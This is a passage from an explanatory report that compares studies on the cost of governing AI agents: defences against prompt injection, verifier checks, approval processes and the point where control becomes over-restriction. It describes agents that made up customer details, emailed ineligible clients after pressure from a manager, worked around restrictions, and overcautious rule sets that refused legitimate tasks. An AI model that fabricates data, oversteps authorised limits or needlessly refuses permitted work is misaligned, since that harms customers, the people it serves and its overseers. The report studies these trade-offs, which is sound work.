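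| Rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| Developed on AgentDyn | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| Developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

In 1,000 attacked tasks, the fitted rules would prevent 79 attacks but also prevent the completion of 218 tasks, or about three for each attack prevented. Replacing them with the rules from elsewhere would prevent another seven attacks and lose another 436 completed tasks, or about 62 for each additional attack prevented. That replacement is over-restrictive unless a successful attack does enormous damage. The estimate of seven is also uncertain, because it corresponds to only two attacks among the 280 test cases.

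The AgentDojo rules unintentionally led to more refusals because they did not cover these tasks, and the system treats unfamiliar actions cautiously. The same thing happened in the other direction. The agent completed 87.8% of AgentDojo's tasks with no defence, 75.5% with rules fitted to those tasks and 22.4% with rules developed on AgentDyn. If the kitchen shop copied a bank's policy, it might raise its governance severity far more than it intended.

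How well rules fit an agent's work also depends on how well they are drafted. When three different models wrote rules from the same AgentDyn examples without human review, between 0.4% and 0.7% of attacks succeeded under each set. But the agent completed 53% of its tasks under the best set and only 28% under the worst. An organisation that checked only security would have considered the three sets nearly equal.

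The fitted results may somewhat overstate how well the rules would work on new tasks. The experiment divided pairs of tasks and attacks between development and testing, so the same task could appear in both with a different attack.

### The price of checking each action

A policy can also cost money without changing how many tasks the agent completes. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In the basic setup, the model acts directly. In the governed setup, the same model plans, proposes an action and checks it against the company's rules, and if the check fails, it must propose another.

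Sah and colleagues counted a success as safe only if the agent broke none of the company's rules while completing the task. In each cell, the first figure is for the basic setup and the second is for the governed one.

| Model and work | All successes | Safe successes | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
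| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The governed agents used at least twice as many tokens as the agents without checks but completed about the same number of tasks. Almost none of GPT-OSS-20B's successes were safe, with or without the checks. More than half of GLM-4-9B's few successes in the shop were safe, also with or without the checks, but it safely completed at most 4.7% of its tasks in either kind of work. The agents often made up customer details. In one run without checks, a customer was reluctant to share identifying information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

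In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one benchmark and nobody has replicated it. The results don't support their summary that "enforcement reduces" safe success, which rose slightly in three of the four cases and stayed at zero in the other. The experiment does show a large loss of useful work for very little gain in safety.

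The experiment also suggests that most of the extra tokens went to the checking process rather than the strictness of the rules. Sah and colleagues tested a third setup with the same planning and checking but only general criteria, without the company's specific rules. Adding those rules changed the number of tokens by less than 6% in every case. This overhead resembles the fixed cost in the earlier loss model. Some of it comes from the planning stage, but the experiment doesn't separate planning from checking. A check by ordinary software, such as comparing a refund with a $200 limit, would use no tokens unless the agent had to try again.

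### When more policies raise success

In one experiment, adding policies helped an agent complete more tasks. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, tested CUGA, an agent built at IBM, on 26 business tasks, mostly questions about recruitment data. Using GPT-OSS-120B, CUGA completed 46.2% of the tasks with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five, averaged over three runs.

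This result seems to contradict Boundary-Bench because the two experiments use the word "policy" for different things. CUGA's wider system can block requests and demand a person's approval, but the five policies in this test do neither. Four are instructions for particular kinds of question, and the fifth is a set of warnings attached to 19 unreliable tools. One instruction explains how to calculate an average. Without it, when asked how many candidates the company usually gets for a job, the agent gave the total of 2,913. With it, the agent divided that total by 40 job openings and answered 73. These policies gave the agent information it lacked, whereas Boundary-Bench took away things an agent could do. Going from no policies to five therefore hardly changed governance severity as this report uses the term.

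Of the five policies, the one closest to a restriction tells the agent which questions its tools can't answer and instructs it to decline them. Without it, the agent asked for irrelevant details or used the wrong tools. The policy corrected five tasks where the agent should have declined, which account for about 19 of the 26 points gained from the first two policies. A limit can thus increase useful work if it keeps the agent from wasting effort on questions it can't answer. A real ban might also do this. If the company had removed the 19 unreliable tools instead of adding warnings, the agent would have had less freedom but might have succeeded just as often, though Shlomov and colleagues did not try this.

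The gain would probably be smaller on other work. Each of the five policies addresses a mistake the agent made on these same 26 tasks, and the experiment doesn't test the policies on new ones. Like the rules in *ActGov*, they fit the test closely, so they look better here than they might on later tasks.

The instructions also take up tokens. In a separate comparison on the same 26 tasks, GPT-OSS-120B used 78% more tokens with the policy system than without it. Because it also completed many more tasks, its tokens per completed task rose by only about 7%. For GPT-4.1, that figure rose by about 40%.

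## Finding the point where control becomes over-restriction

Once an organisation knows how many violations its agent commits and how many tasks it completes at each level of a ladder, it can look for the level at which to stop. Suppose the kitchen shop gives its refund agent 1,000 similar tasks at each of its five levels, from logging only (level 0) to asking before every action (level 4). The shop judges every level against the same list of authority violations and counts at most one violation per task. A task is complete if the customer gets the right result within a day. These are invented results:

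| Level | Violations | Completed tasks | Violations prevented by this step | Tasks lost at this step | Tasks lost per violation prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 800 | | | |
| 1 | 25 | 790 | 35 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 760 | 17 | 30 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 640 | 2 | 120 | 60 |
| 4 | 5 | 420 | 1 | 220 | 220 |

The ban on paying strangers at level 1 prevents 35 violations and loses 10 tasks, or about 0.3 tasks for each violation prevented. Requiring approval for refunds above $200, at level 2, loses about 1.8 tasks per violation prevented. Lowering that threshold to $50, at level 3, loses 60 tasks per violation prevented, because many more ordinary refunds wait for the manager and the change prevents only two more violations. Level 4 loses 220 tasks per violation prevented.

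Each of these figures compares a level with the one just below it. Comparing level 4 directly with level 0 would give 380 tasks lost for 55 violations prevented, or about 7 tasks per violation, which greatly understates the ratio for the last two steps.

### How many tasks a violation is worth

The table doesn't show where to stop, because that depends on how many completed tasks the shop would give up to prevent one violation. If this weight is w, the value of a level is

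completed tasks − w × violations.

| Level | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 10 | Value if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 | 200 | −5,200 |
| 1 | **765** | 540 | −1,710 |
| 2 | 752 | **680** | −40 |
| 3 | 634 | 580 | **40** |
| 4 | 415 | 370 | −80 |

The turning point is level 1 if a violation is as bad as losing one task, level 2 if it is as bad as losing 10, and level 3 if it is as bad as losing 100. The shop can find the same levels from the first table by moving up a level as long as doing so loses fewer than w tasks (1, 10 or 100) for each violation it prevents.

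The shop doesn't need to know the weight precisely, because level 2 is best for any weight between about 1.8 and 60. If a wrongful refund costs the shop $90 on average and a completed task saves it $9 of a clerk's time, the weight is 10, and either estimate could be wrong by a factor of five without changing the choice. The shop should still settle on a weight before it sees the results, since anyone who already prefers level 1, 2 or 3 could otherwise pick a weight that favors that level.

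Level 4 beats the other levels only if one violation outweighs 220 tasks. But at any weight above about 107 tasks, every level has a negative value, so the shop would do better not to use the agent at all.

A single weight also treats all violations as equally bad. If some involve $400 and others $60, the shop should add up the money lost at each level instead of counting violations.

Stopping at the first step that greatly reduces the agent's usefulness can be a mistake if the rule added at that step works only together with the next one. For example, the shop's cap on each refund works only if the shop also limits each order to one refund.

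Which tasks a step loses also matters. Some may be blocked by design, like seven of the tasks in Boundary-Bench. If 100 of the 120 tasks lost at level 3 were of one kind that a clerk could easily take over, only the other 20 would count as losses, or 10 per violation prevented instead of 60.

### Differences too small to measure

The shop can't tell whether level 3 is safer than level 2. If the two levels were equally safe, each of the 14 violations would be as likely to occur at one level as at the other, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 6 would occur 79% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine fewer violations per 1,000 tasks at level 3 to about five more.

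The cost of the step is much clearer. Level 3 loses 120 tasks, with a margin of about 80 to 160.

The weight determines whether the uncertainty matters. At a weight of 10, level 2 would probably remain the better choice even if level 3 really prevented nine violations, because preventing each one would mean losing about 13 tasks. At a weight of 100, the argument for level 3 depends entirely on two violations that may be due to chance.

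The shop would need about 27,000 tasks at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.8% and 0.6%. It might learn more by reading the eight violations from level 2. The level 3 rule directly affects only orders with refunds between $50 and $200, so it would not have stopped any of the eight if none was in that range.

### Levels that no weight can justify

Some settings are bad choices no matter how much weight violations get. A setting is dominated if another does at least as well on both violations and completed tasks, and better on at least one. Suppose a consultant proposes a rule that leads to 9 violations and 700 completed tasks. Level 2 has fewer violations and more completed tasks, so the shop can reject the proposal without choosing a weight.

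The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier. All five of the shop's levels are on it, because each step reduces both violations and completed tasks. But level 3's place is doubtful. If its true violation rate is no lower than level 2's, level 2 dominates it.

A setting can be on the frontier and still never be the best choice. For example, none of the five levels would dominate a setting with 20 violations and 765 completed tasks. But the shop could do better on both counts by using level 1 for half its customers and level 2 for the rest, which would average 16.5 violations and 775 completed tasks.

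### A frontier from simulated agents

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulates groups of agents that do business with one another. Its framework, SWARM, estimates the probability p that each interaction is beneficial. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over the interactions that agents accept, and welfare is the value the group gets from them.

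In Aiersilan and Savitt's main comparison, toxicity was the same under strict governance as under no governance (0.300), and welfare was 40% lower (108.5 instead of 181.4). They conclude that the rules took value out of the system without making it materially safer. But the strictly governed group had seven agents instead of five, including an "adversarial" agent that set out to cause harm, and harmful interactions in that group also did more damage. Because the rules were applied to a group more prone to harm, equal toxicity could mean that they worked.

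The researchers also changed one rule at a time within the strict scenario, which is a much better test. One rule is a "circuit breaker" that temporarily freezes an agent if its recent toxicity exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

| Freezing threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
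| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |

Every other setting dominates the strictest one, probably because the strictest one freezes good agents as well as bad ones. Honest agents in SWARM have an average toxicity of about 0.26, and even a perfect interaction scores 0.12, because the formula for p never gives complete certainty. A threshold of 0.20 therefore catches agents that are behaving as well as anyone could expect.

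Aiersilan and Savitt call 0.35 the optimal threshold. It has the lowest toxicity, but welfare is 38.5 units lower than at 0.65, while toxicity is 0.027 lower. Both settings are on the frontier, so choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give toxicity relative to welfare.

The other rules showed no such trade-off. Raising a tax on interactions from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly. Auditing half of all interactions instead of none lowered welfare by about 5 and left toxicity almost unchanged. In a separate test, the researchers charged agents for the harm they caused. Raising the charge from zero to the full amount cut welfare from 262 to −68, while toxicity stayed at exactly 0.315.

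That last result occurs because the agents follow fixed scripts, so a charge reduces their payoffs without improving their behavior. Welfare falls by 33 for each additional tenth of the harm charged. A freeze can affect toxicity because it removes an agent whether or not the agent responds. When Aiersilan and Savitt let the threshold for accepting interactions adapt in a companion simulation, toxicity at the full charge was 34% lower than with a fixed threshold, and welfare was 137% higher. SWARM's main results are therefore weak evidence against using taxes, audits and charges on agents that can learn.

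### Counting only completions that follow the rules

Many studies avoid choosing a weight by combining work and compliance in one score. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) propose one called Completion-under-Policy (CuP). A task scores 1 if the agent completes it without breaking any rule and 0 otherwise, and CuP is the average over all tasks.

The benchmark has 375 tasks in three web applications used for software development, online sales and customer records. Each task has written rules, such as asking the user before deleting a record. The researchers tested three agents, all built on the older model GPT-4o.

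| Agent | Completed tasks | Completed within the rules (CuP) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% within the rules. They therefore broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed, which the completion rate alone would not show.

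CuP still contains an implicit weight. If every violation in the kitchen shop's test happened in a task that the agent otherwise completed, CuP would subtract one task for each violation, and level 1 would score best, as it does with a weight of 1. If they all happened in tasks that the agent failed anyway, CuP wouldn't count them, and level 0 would score best. A shop that considers a wrongful refund as bad as 10 lost tasks should choose level 2, which wouldn't score best under CuP in either case.

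The gap between completion and CuP can also mislead. WebVoyager has the narrowest gap, breaking a rule in only about a fifth of the tasks it completed. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent's weakness, since it seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply.

These scores also count the best of three attempts at each task. That may suit a benchmark better than real payments, where a customer can't undo the earlier attempts. When Levy and colleagues required success within the rules on all three attempts, AgentWorkflowMemory's score fell from 20% to 5%.

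CuP was 18.2% on tasks with one active rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the completion rate hardly changed. This drop doesn't measure over-restriction, because each extra rule gives the agent another way to fail on CuP. An agent that independently follows each rule 90% of the time will follow all five rules in only 59% of tasks, even if the extra rules don't hinder its work. To compare levels of a ladder with CuP, a researcher should judge every level by the same full list of rules, including those not yet in force.

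### A score that multiplies four goals

De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, multiply several measures, so that doing badly on one lowers the whole score. In their simulation, a language model designs campaigns to persuade 80 simple agents in a network to cooperate. Many of the available campaigns use fear or misleading claims. The score is

cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness.

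Autonomy here means the agents' freedom from pressure, integrity means campaigns don't distort the agents' beliefs, and fairness means well-connected agents don't face much more pressure than the rest.

The simulation compares three regimes. Without constraints, software picks the campaign it expects to increase cooperation most. With a simple filter, it rejects forbidden campaigns and runs the most intense of those that remain. Full governance uses the same filter but favours gentler campaigns. It also reduces each campaign's effect by 30% and makes it fade faster.

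| Regime | Cooperation | Autonomy | Integrity | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.959 | 0.888 | 0.645 |
| Simple filter | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.733 |
| Full governance | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.741 |

The filter accounts for most of the gain. Full governance lowers cooperation by another 0.032 and raises the combined score by only 0.008. When de Curtò and de Zarzà repeated the simulation with five different sets of random numbers, they could not clearly distinguish the two governed regimes, though both did much better than the unconstrained one.

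The choice of formula also helps full governance. The simulation doesn't observe autonomy but calculates it as

autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × average influence,

where an agent's influence is its exposure to campaigns times its susceptibility to them. Full governance reduces exposure directly, so it was bound to do well on this measure. Nothing in the simulation fixes the number 0.18. Halving it would put the simple filter slightly ahead, at about 0.749 against 0.747. Leaving autonomy out altogether would widen the filter's lead, to about 0.764 against 0.752, and would put the unconstrained regime close behind at 0.743.

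Multiplying the scores for different goals trades them off against each other just as weights do, but the trade-off is harder to see. In the kitchen shop's example, multiplying the share of tasks completed by the share without a violation would favour level 1, which is right only for a shop that gives violations little weight. The simulation also has no regime stricter than full governance, such as a ban on all campaigns, so it can't show where over-restriction would begin.

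### An index that favours the middle

One simulation includes a setting meant to be too strict. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models a whole society with equations for four quantities that affect one another over time: human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Its "coexistence index" is high if the first three are all high and conflict is low.

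| Governance | Coexistence index | AI domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Moderate governance easily gets the highest score, but excessive governance prevents AI domination just as well. Excessive governance scores badly partly because conflict is higher and partly because it suppresses AI development, which the index treats as good in itself. The model defines "excessive" governance by its strong penalty on AI development, so the low score is close to being true by definition. An organisation that wants an agent only for its work would need an index that measures that work.

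The preference for moderate governance comes from the index and the equations chosen for the simulation, not from Chakraborty's mathematical results. Those results give a condition under which the society always settles into a single stable state, and increasing the governance term makes that condition easier to meet, with no upper limit. That state need not be a good one, though.

Even moderate governance doesn't guarantee a good result in the model. Across 1,225 combinations of starting levels of AI development and governance, 52.5% ended in coexistence and 40.5% in AI domination. The outcome depended mostly on how advanced AI was at the start. Chakraborty describes the simulations as checks on the theory's internal consistency, not measurements of real societies. Like the earlier loss model, they show that a moderate level of governance can be best under certain assumptions.

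### Autonomy in three parts, and the share of work blocked

At the bank Santander, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, describe autonomy as a vector, a list of separate values:

autonomy = (cognition, selection, action).

Cognition is the agent's freedom to reason, selection is its power over which options people see, and action is its power to carry out a decision. An agent that can't spend money may still control a purchase if it shows the manager only one supplier. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz describe their design with a vector of these three values, but they don't measure them. They would leave cognition free and restrict selection and action. In their system, fixed software draws up the list of options, the agent scores them, and other software chooses which to show, partly by lottery.

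They tested the system on 15 financial tasks, with and without attempts by the agent to manipulate the selection. To measure the cost of the rules, they define "governance debt" as

governance debt = (runs with no action + blocked runs) ÷ all runs.

| Rules | Governance debt | Successful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 0.011 | 45.3% |
| Standard set without the rule for varied options | 0.000 | 57.3% |
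| Much stricter limit on risk | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| One additional item of required information | 1.000 | 0.0% |

Both of the stricter settings stopped every manipulation by blocking every run. One raised the required score on risk from 0.3 to 0.95. No values in between were tested, so the turning point could be anywhere in that range. The other only required each option to state its model version, but probably none of them did. A single documentation requirement can therefore be as severe as a drastic limit on risk.

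Governance debt is useful mainly for exposing security scores that come from blocking everything, but it can't show whether a particular block was right. If the kitchen shop's rules stopped 30% of refunds, its governance debt would be 0.3 whether those requests were all fraudulent or all legitimate. Small differences also mean little here, because a debt of 0.011 is about one blocked run in 90.

In a sequel, *Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), the same researchers let the system learn from feedback which of seven specialist agents to use. Without limits, the system can learn to rely on one agent almost every time, so the governed version caps how concentrated its choices may become. The paper redefines governance debt as the share of steps at which learning triggers a safeguard.

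| Work | Average reward, without and with limits | Final concentration on one agent, without and with limits | Governance debt with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud | 0.362 → 0.358 | 1.000 → 0.942 | 0.004 |
| Monitoring payments | 0.374 → 0.372 | 0.985 → 0.950 | 0.188 |
| Business reviews | 0.283 → 0.283 | 0.442 → 0.442 | 0.000 |

In payment monitoring, the safeguards intervened at almost a fifth of the steps but barely reduced the reward. In the earlier experiment, a governance debt of 1 meant that no work got done. Governance debt measures how often rules intervene, so an organisation has to find out separately how much each intervention reduces performance.

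The limits appear to reduce the results only slightly here, partly because they are loose enough to let one agent keep about 95% of the work. The feedback is also always correct, and the rewards are artificial. With a biased evaluator, learning could concentrate the work on a bad agent, and the same limits might then improve the results.

### Pricing missed harm, wrongful punishment and effort

A count of blocked runs leaves out both harm that gets through and the effort of enforcement. Itkin (2026), in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, combines these costs with the cost of punishing the wrong people. The simulation has 240 users in six online communities, who post harmless, productive or dangerous content. A regulator punishes users on the basis of a classifier that sometimes mislabels them. The governance loss is

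L = a × (M × D) + b × (F × P) + c × u².

The first term measures missed harm among "bridge" users, who connect different communities. M is the share of bridge users who are dangerous but whom the classifier labels safe, and D is the share who are actually doing dangerous things. The second term measures wrongful punishment, where F is the share of bridge users whom the classifier wrongly labels dangerous and P is the share of all users punished. The last term measures the burden of control, where u is the average probability of punishment. The weights a, b and c set how much each term matters.

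Multiplying M by D means a poor classifier does no harm if there is no dangerous activity to miss, and multiplying F by P means false alarms do no harm if the regulator never punishes anyone. In the kitchen shop, the three terms would correspond to fraudulent refunds that get through, deserving customers refused, and the manager's time. The shop's earlier calculation left out the manager's time, which made levels 3 and 4 look better than they were.

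With all three weights set to 1, the loss was 0.039 under a perfect classifier, all of it from control effort. It rose to 0.057 when the classifier missed many dangerous users and to 0.088 when it raised many false alarms. The average usefulness of what the users produced stayed at about 2.21 in all three cases, so an organisation that tracked only usefulness could not have told the classifiers apart.

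This result comes partly from the formula. Itkin sets the classifier's error rates and then includes them in the loss, so more errors are likely to increase it. Simple error rates for the whole population also revealed the difference, but the formula shows which part of the loss has grown. The classifiers ranked in the same order under all 27 sets of weights that Itkin tried.

The focus on bridge users is another assumption. When users affected only their immediate neighbours, dangerous content from bridge users spread no further than the same content from others. When Itkin allowed content to pass from user to user and there were enough links between communities, a user's position mattered a great deal, but the important factor was how many connections the user had.

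The squared term also favours moderation, since doubling the average probability of punishment quadruples the cost of control. But Itkin found no clear turning point when varying the strictness towards suspicious bridge users. With many false alarms, the loss was 0.087 at the mildest setting and 0.090 at the strictest. With many missed dangers, the strictest setting did best. Both differences could be due to chance, but their directions make sense because strictness does more damage when the classifier often accuses the wrong people.

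Itkin also tested an automatic regulator that adjusted its own strictness. Its reward fell with the number of false alarms and, twice as steeply, with the number of dangerous bridge users. The reward did not penalize punishment itself, and the classifier's false alarms did not depend on strictness, so the regulator could improve its reward only by becoming stricter. It settled at about the same fairly strict setting under every classifier, even the one that raised many false alarms, where its loss was 0.091.

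## How agents and people respond to stricter rules

In the kitchen shop's invented results, level 2 was the best choice over a wide range of weights, but those results came from one agent and one manager. Another model might lose track of its work under the same rules, and a busier manager might approve whatever the agent sent. So the turning point can move even if the rules stay the same.

### Long procedures and spare capacity

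In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi gave the same governance procedure to models of very different strength. The procedure, a text of about 5,200 characters placed before each task, sets out a work cycle and lists nine kinds of decision that agents must not make alone, such as legal and privacy decisions. No software enforces it, and much of it consists of instructions on how to work rather than prohibitions.

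The tasks come from CHI-Bench, a benchmark of 75 administrative healthcare cases. The agent has 87 tools in 20 simulated applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents. A third of the cases concern prior authorisation, in which a doctor or hospital asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. Another third concern utilisation management, the insurer's side of such requests, and the rest concern care management, which is continuing support for patients. An agent passes a case only if its work satisfies every required check, but it also gets a partial score from 0 to 1.

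With Claude Opus 4.8, the procedure raised the pass rate from 24% to 40% in prior authorisation and from 8% to 16% in utilisation management. Other models responded differently. The table shows how the procedure changed their average partial scores.

| Model | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (about 4 billion parameters) | +0.005 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.028 | −0.034 |
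| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | −0.114 | +0.077 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.014 | +0.006 |
| Kimi 2.7-code | +0.056 | −0.021 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.056 | −0.248 |

Qwen3.6 did better with a single sentence of instruction than with the full procedure. The sentence told the agent to reread every change it made and confirm that the system had saved it. On 20 cases, the average partial score was 0.431 with no added instructions, 0.393 with the full procedure, 0.478 with a version of the procedure cut to about 1,200 characters, and 0.590 with the single sentence. The agent passed two cases with no added instructions, one with the full procedure, and four with the single sentence.

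Johnson and Naimi attribute this to spare capacity. A model has to track the procedure while it works on the case, so a long text can leave too little capacity for the case if the model is already struggling. The weaker models' most common mistake was to change a record and move on without checking it, which the short sentence directly addresses. Johnson and Naimi advise organisations to add only as much procedure as a model can handle.

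The shortened version's better score fits this account, but nobody measured spare capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are strong models that should have had plenty, yet the procedure helped neither on prior authorisation cases. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% with or without it, and Claude Fable 5 fell from 20% to 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in one kind of work and got much worse in another. The samples are also small, so a rise from two passes to four could easily be chance. Johnson and Naimi propose a better test, which is to vary how much room the same model has to reason and see whether the procedure's effect changes.

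The wording of a procedure can also do harm. In some cases, a tool recommends submitting a request although the patient's file contains a reason not to. One strong model always overruled the tool, while another always followed it. The procedure's instruction to "never leave a determination blank" made the problem worse, and adding permission to overrule the tool changed nothing. The researchers then rewrote the passage so that denying a request, not submitting it, asking for more information and passing it to a person all counted as finished work. One persistently failing case went from a score of zero to a full pass. They have not checked whether the new wording also leads agents to turn down requests they should approve.

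### Telling the agent what finished work looks like

Instructions written for each case produced the largest improvement. Opus 4.8 passed 40% of prior authorisation cases with the uniform procedure and 68% with a "definition of done", a list of what the finished work must contain. The list draws on the case's own policy and on published standards, but not on the benchmark's hidden answers. One entry told the agent to use the diagnosis and billing codes in the patient's chart instead of the codes a textbook would recommend. In the kitchen shop, "handle refunds carefully" might become "record the order number, a photograph of the damage and the original card before refunding".

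Johnson and Naimi describe this as replacing the uniform procedure, but the agent kept the procedure and also received general advice on making decisions. When they removed only the facts about each case, the pass rate was 48%. The general advice therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 28-point rise and the facts for about 20. The 20 points are uncertain, because adding the facts turned seven failures into passes but also two passes into failures.

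A bigger problem is that the researchers had refined those facts by studying failures on the same 25 cases. Like the policies in the CUGA experiment, the facts may work better on the test than on new work. The approach also raised the pass rate in utilisation management from 16% to 39%. In care management, however, Opus passed 56% of cases with the uniform procedure and 40% with the specific one. The procedure may not explain that difference, because the care management runs used different simulated patients.

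### Enforcement without guidance

*Intent Drift at SME Scale*, by Ilia Voroshilov, studies a simulated asset management firm in Hong Kong with 38 staff. The firm's agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 of the 415 contact records met all three conditions. A manager then sent up to six messages complaining about the small number of recipients, but never gave permission to contact anyone else.

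When the agent's instructions said only that it helped with client communications, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, reaching 220 people in the worst run. When the instructions stated who was eligible, the agent, given the same six messages, emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs.

Voroshilov then added three protections. The system repeated the agent's purpose and limits at every turn, the search tool did not return ineligible contacts, and software checked each email just before it went out. A log also recorded the agent's actions without affecting them. With these measures in place, the agent contacted no ineligible people in 15 runs.

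It also contacted none in the 15 runs without the search restriction. The agent still searched too widely in 11 of them, but it never tried to email the wrong people, so the final check blocked nothing. With only the final check and the log, the agent searched too widely in every run and attempted between 2 and 12 forbidden emails per run, and the check blocked them all.

Voroshilov concludes that each protection was sufficient alone. The evidence is clearest for the final check. Repeating the statement of purpose was probably sufficient too, but stating it only once, at the start, failed in 4 of 15 runs, and the difference between that and no failures with the repeated statement could be chance. No run used the search restriction by itself, so that it was sufficient is inferred from how it works.

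The protections differed more in how efficiently the agent worked. With the final check alone, it took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under the full set, and in two runs it emailed nobody. It didn't know who was eligible, so it kept proposing recipients and being refused. Agents in Boundary-Bench similarly spent time on workarounds for restrictions they hadn't been told about. Telling the agent about a limit may therefore be worthwhile even when software already enforces it. This adds little security, but it can save the agent from finding the limit by trial and error.

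The firm's records also affected which limit the agent ignored. With one set of contacts, it relaxed the requirement that recipients be professional investors but respected the consent requirement. With another set, where relaxing the consent requirement made far more contacts available, it relaxed that requirement in all 15 runs. The model and instructions were the same, so a company can't rely on another company's test to learn which of its own rules most needs enforcing. The evidence comes from one invented firm and almost entirely from DeepSeek's chat model. Voroshilov also has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

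### People who write their own rules

When a rule's outcome is "ask", its effect depends on the person who answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the person's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

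One group approved or refused each action. In the second, an AI model reviewed each action and either let it through or sent it to the person. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI review first | Own rules |
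|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. The gap between them and the people who approved every action is too large to put down to chance, but their gap with the AI review group is less certain. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the pattern was the same among randomly assigned participants.

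The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Choosing "never" for private information would have stopped two overreach actions without blocking any required work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

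Their high approval rate is harder to explain. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since they answered fewer requests than the group that decided every action. Comparing approval rates is a little unfair, because "never" rules removed some requests that cautious people would have refused. But even counting those automatic refusals, 60% of the overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

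The AI reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, but people still approved 46% of them, so better detection would not have helped that group. Participants in all three groups reported about the same high level of control, so an organisation can't judge its approval process by asking staff whether they feel in charge. The simulation took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data, so people might be more careful with their own bank accounts.

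### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with answering many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't accept everything.

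Most commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

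The testers were working on a practice project and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers might do better at work. Those who got through more than 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check its default. Still, the setting alone probably doesn't explain such a low rate.

More requests can reduce scrutiny because they leave less time for each one and usually make bad requests rarer, so that approving without reading nearly always turns out well. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent proposes ten wrongful refunds a month, eight of them above $200. At level 2, where the threshold is $200, the manager sees 40 requests, including those eight. At level 3, where the threshold is $50, the manager sees 400 requests, including all ten. A manager who approved everything would be right 80% of the time at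 level 2 and 97.5% of the time at level 3.
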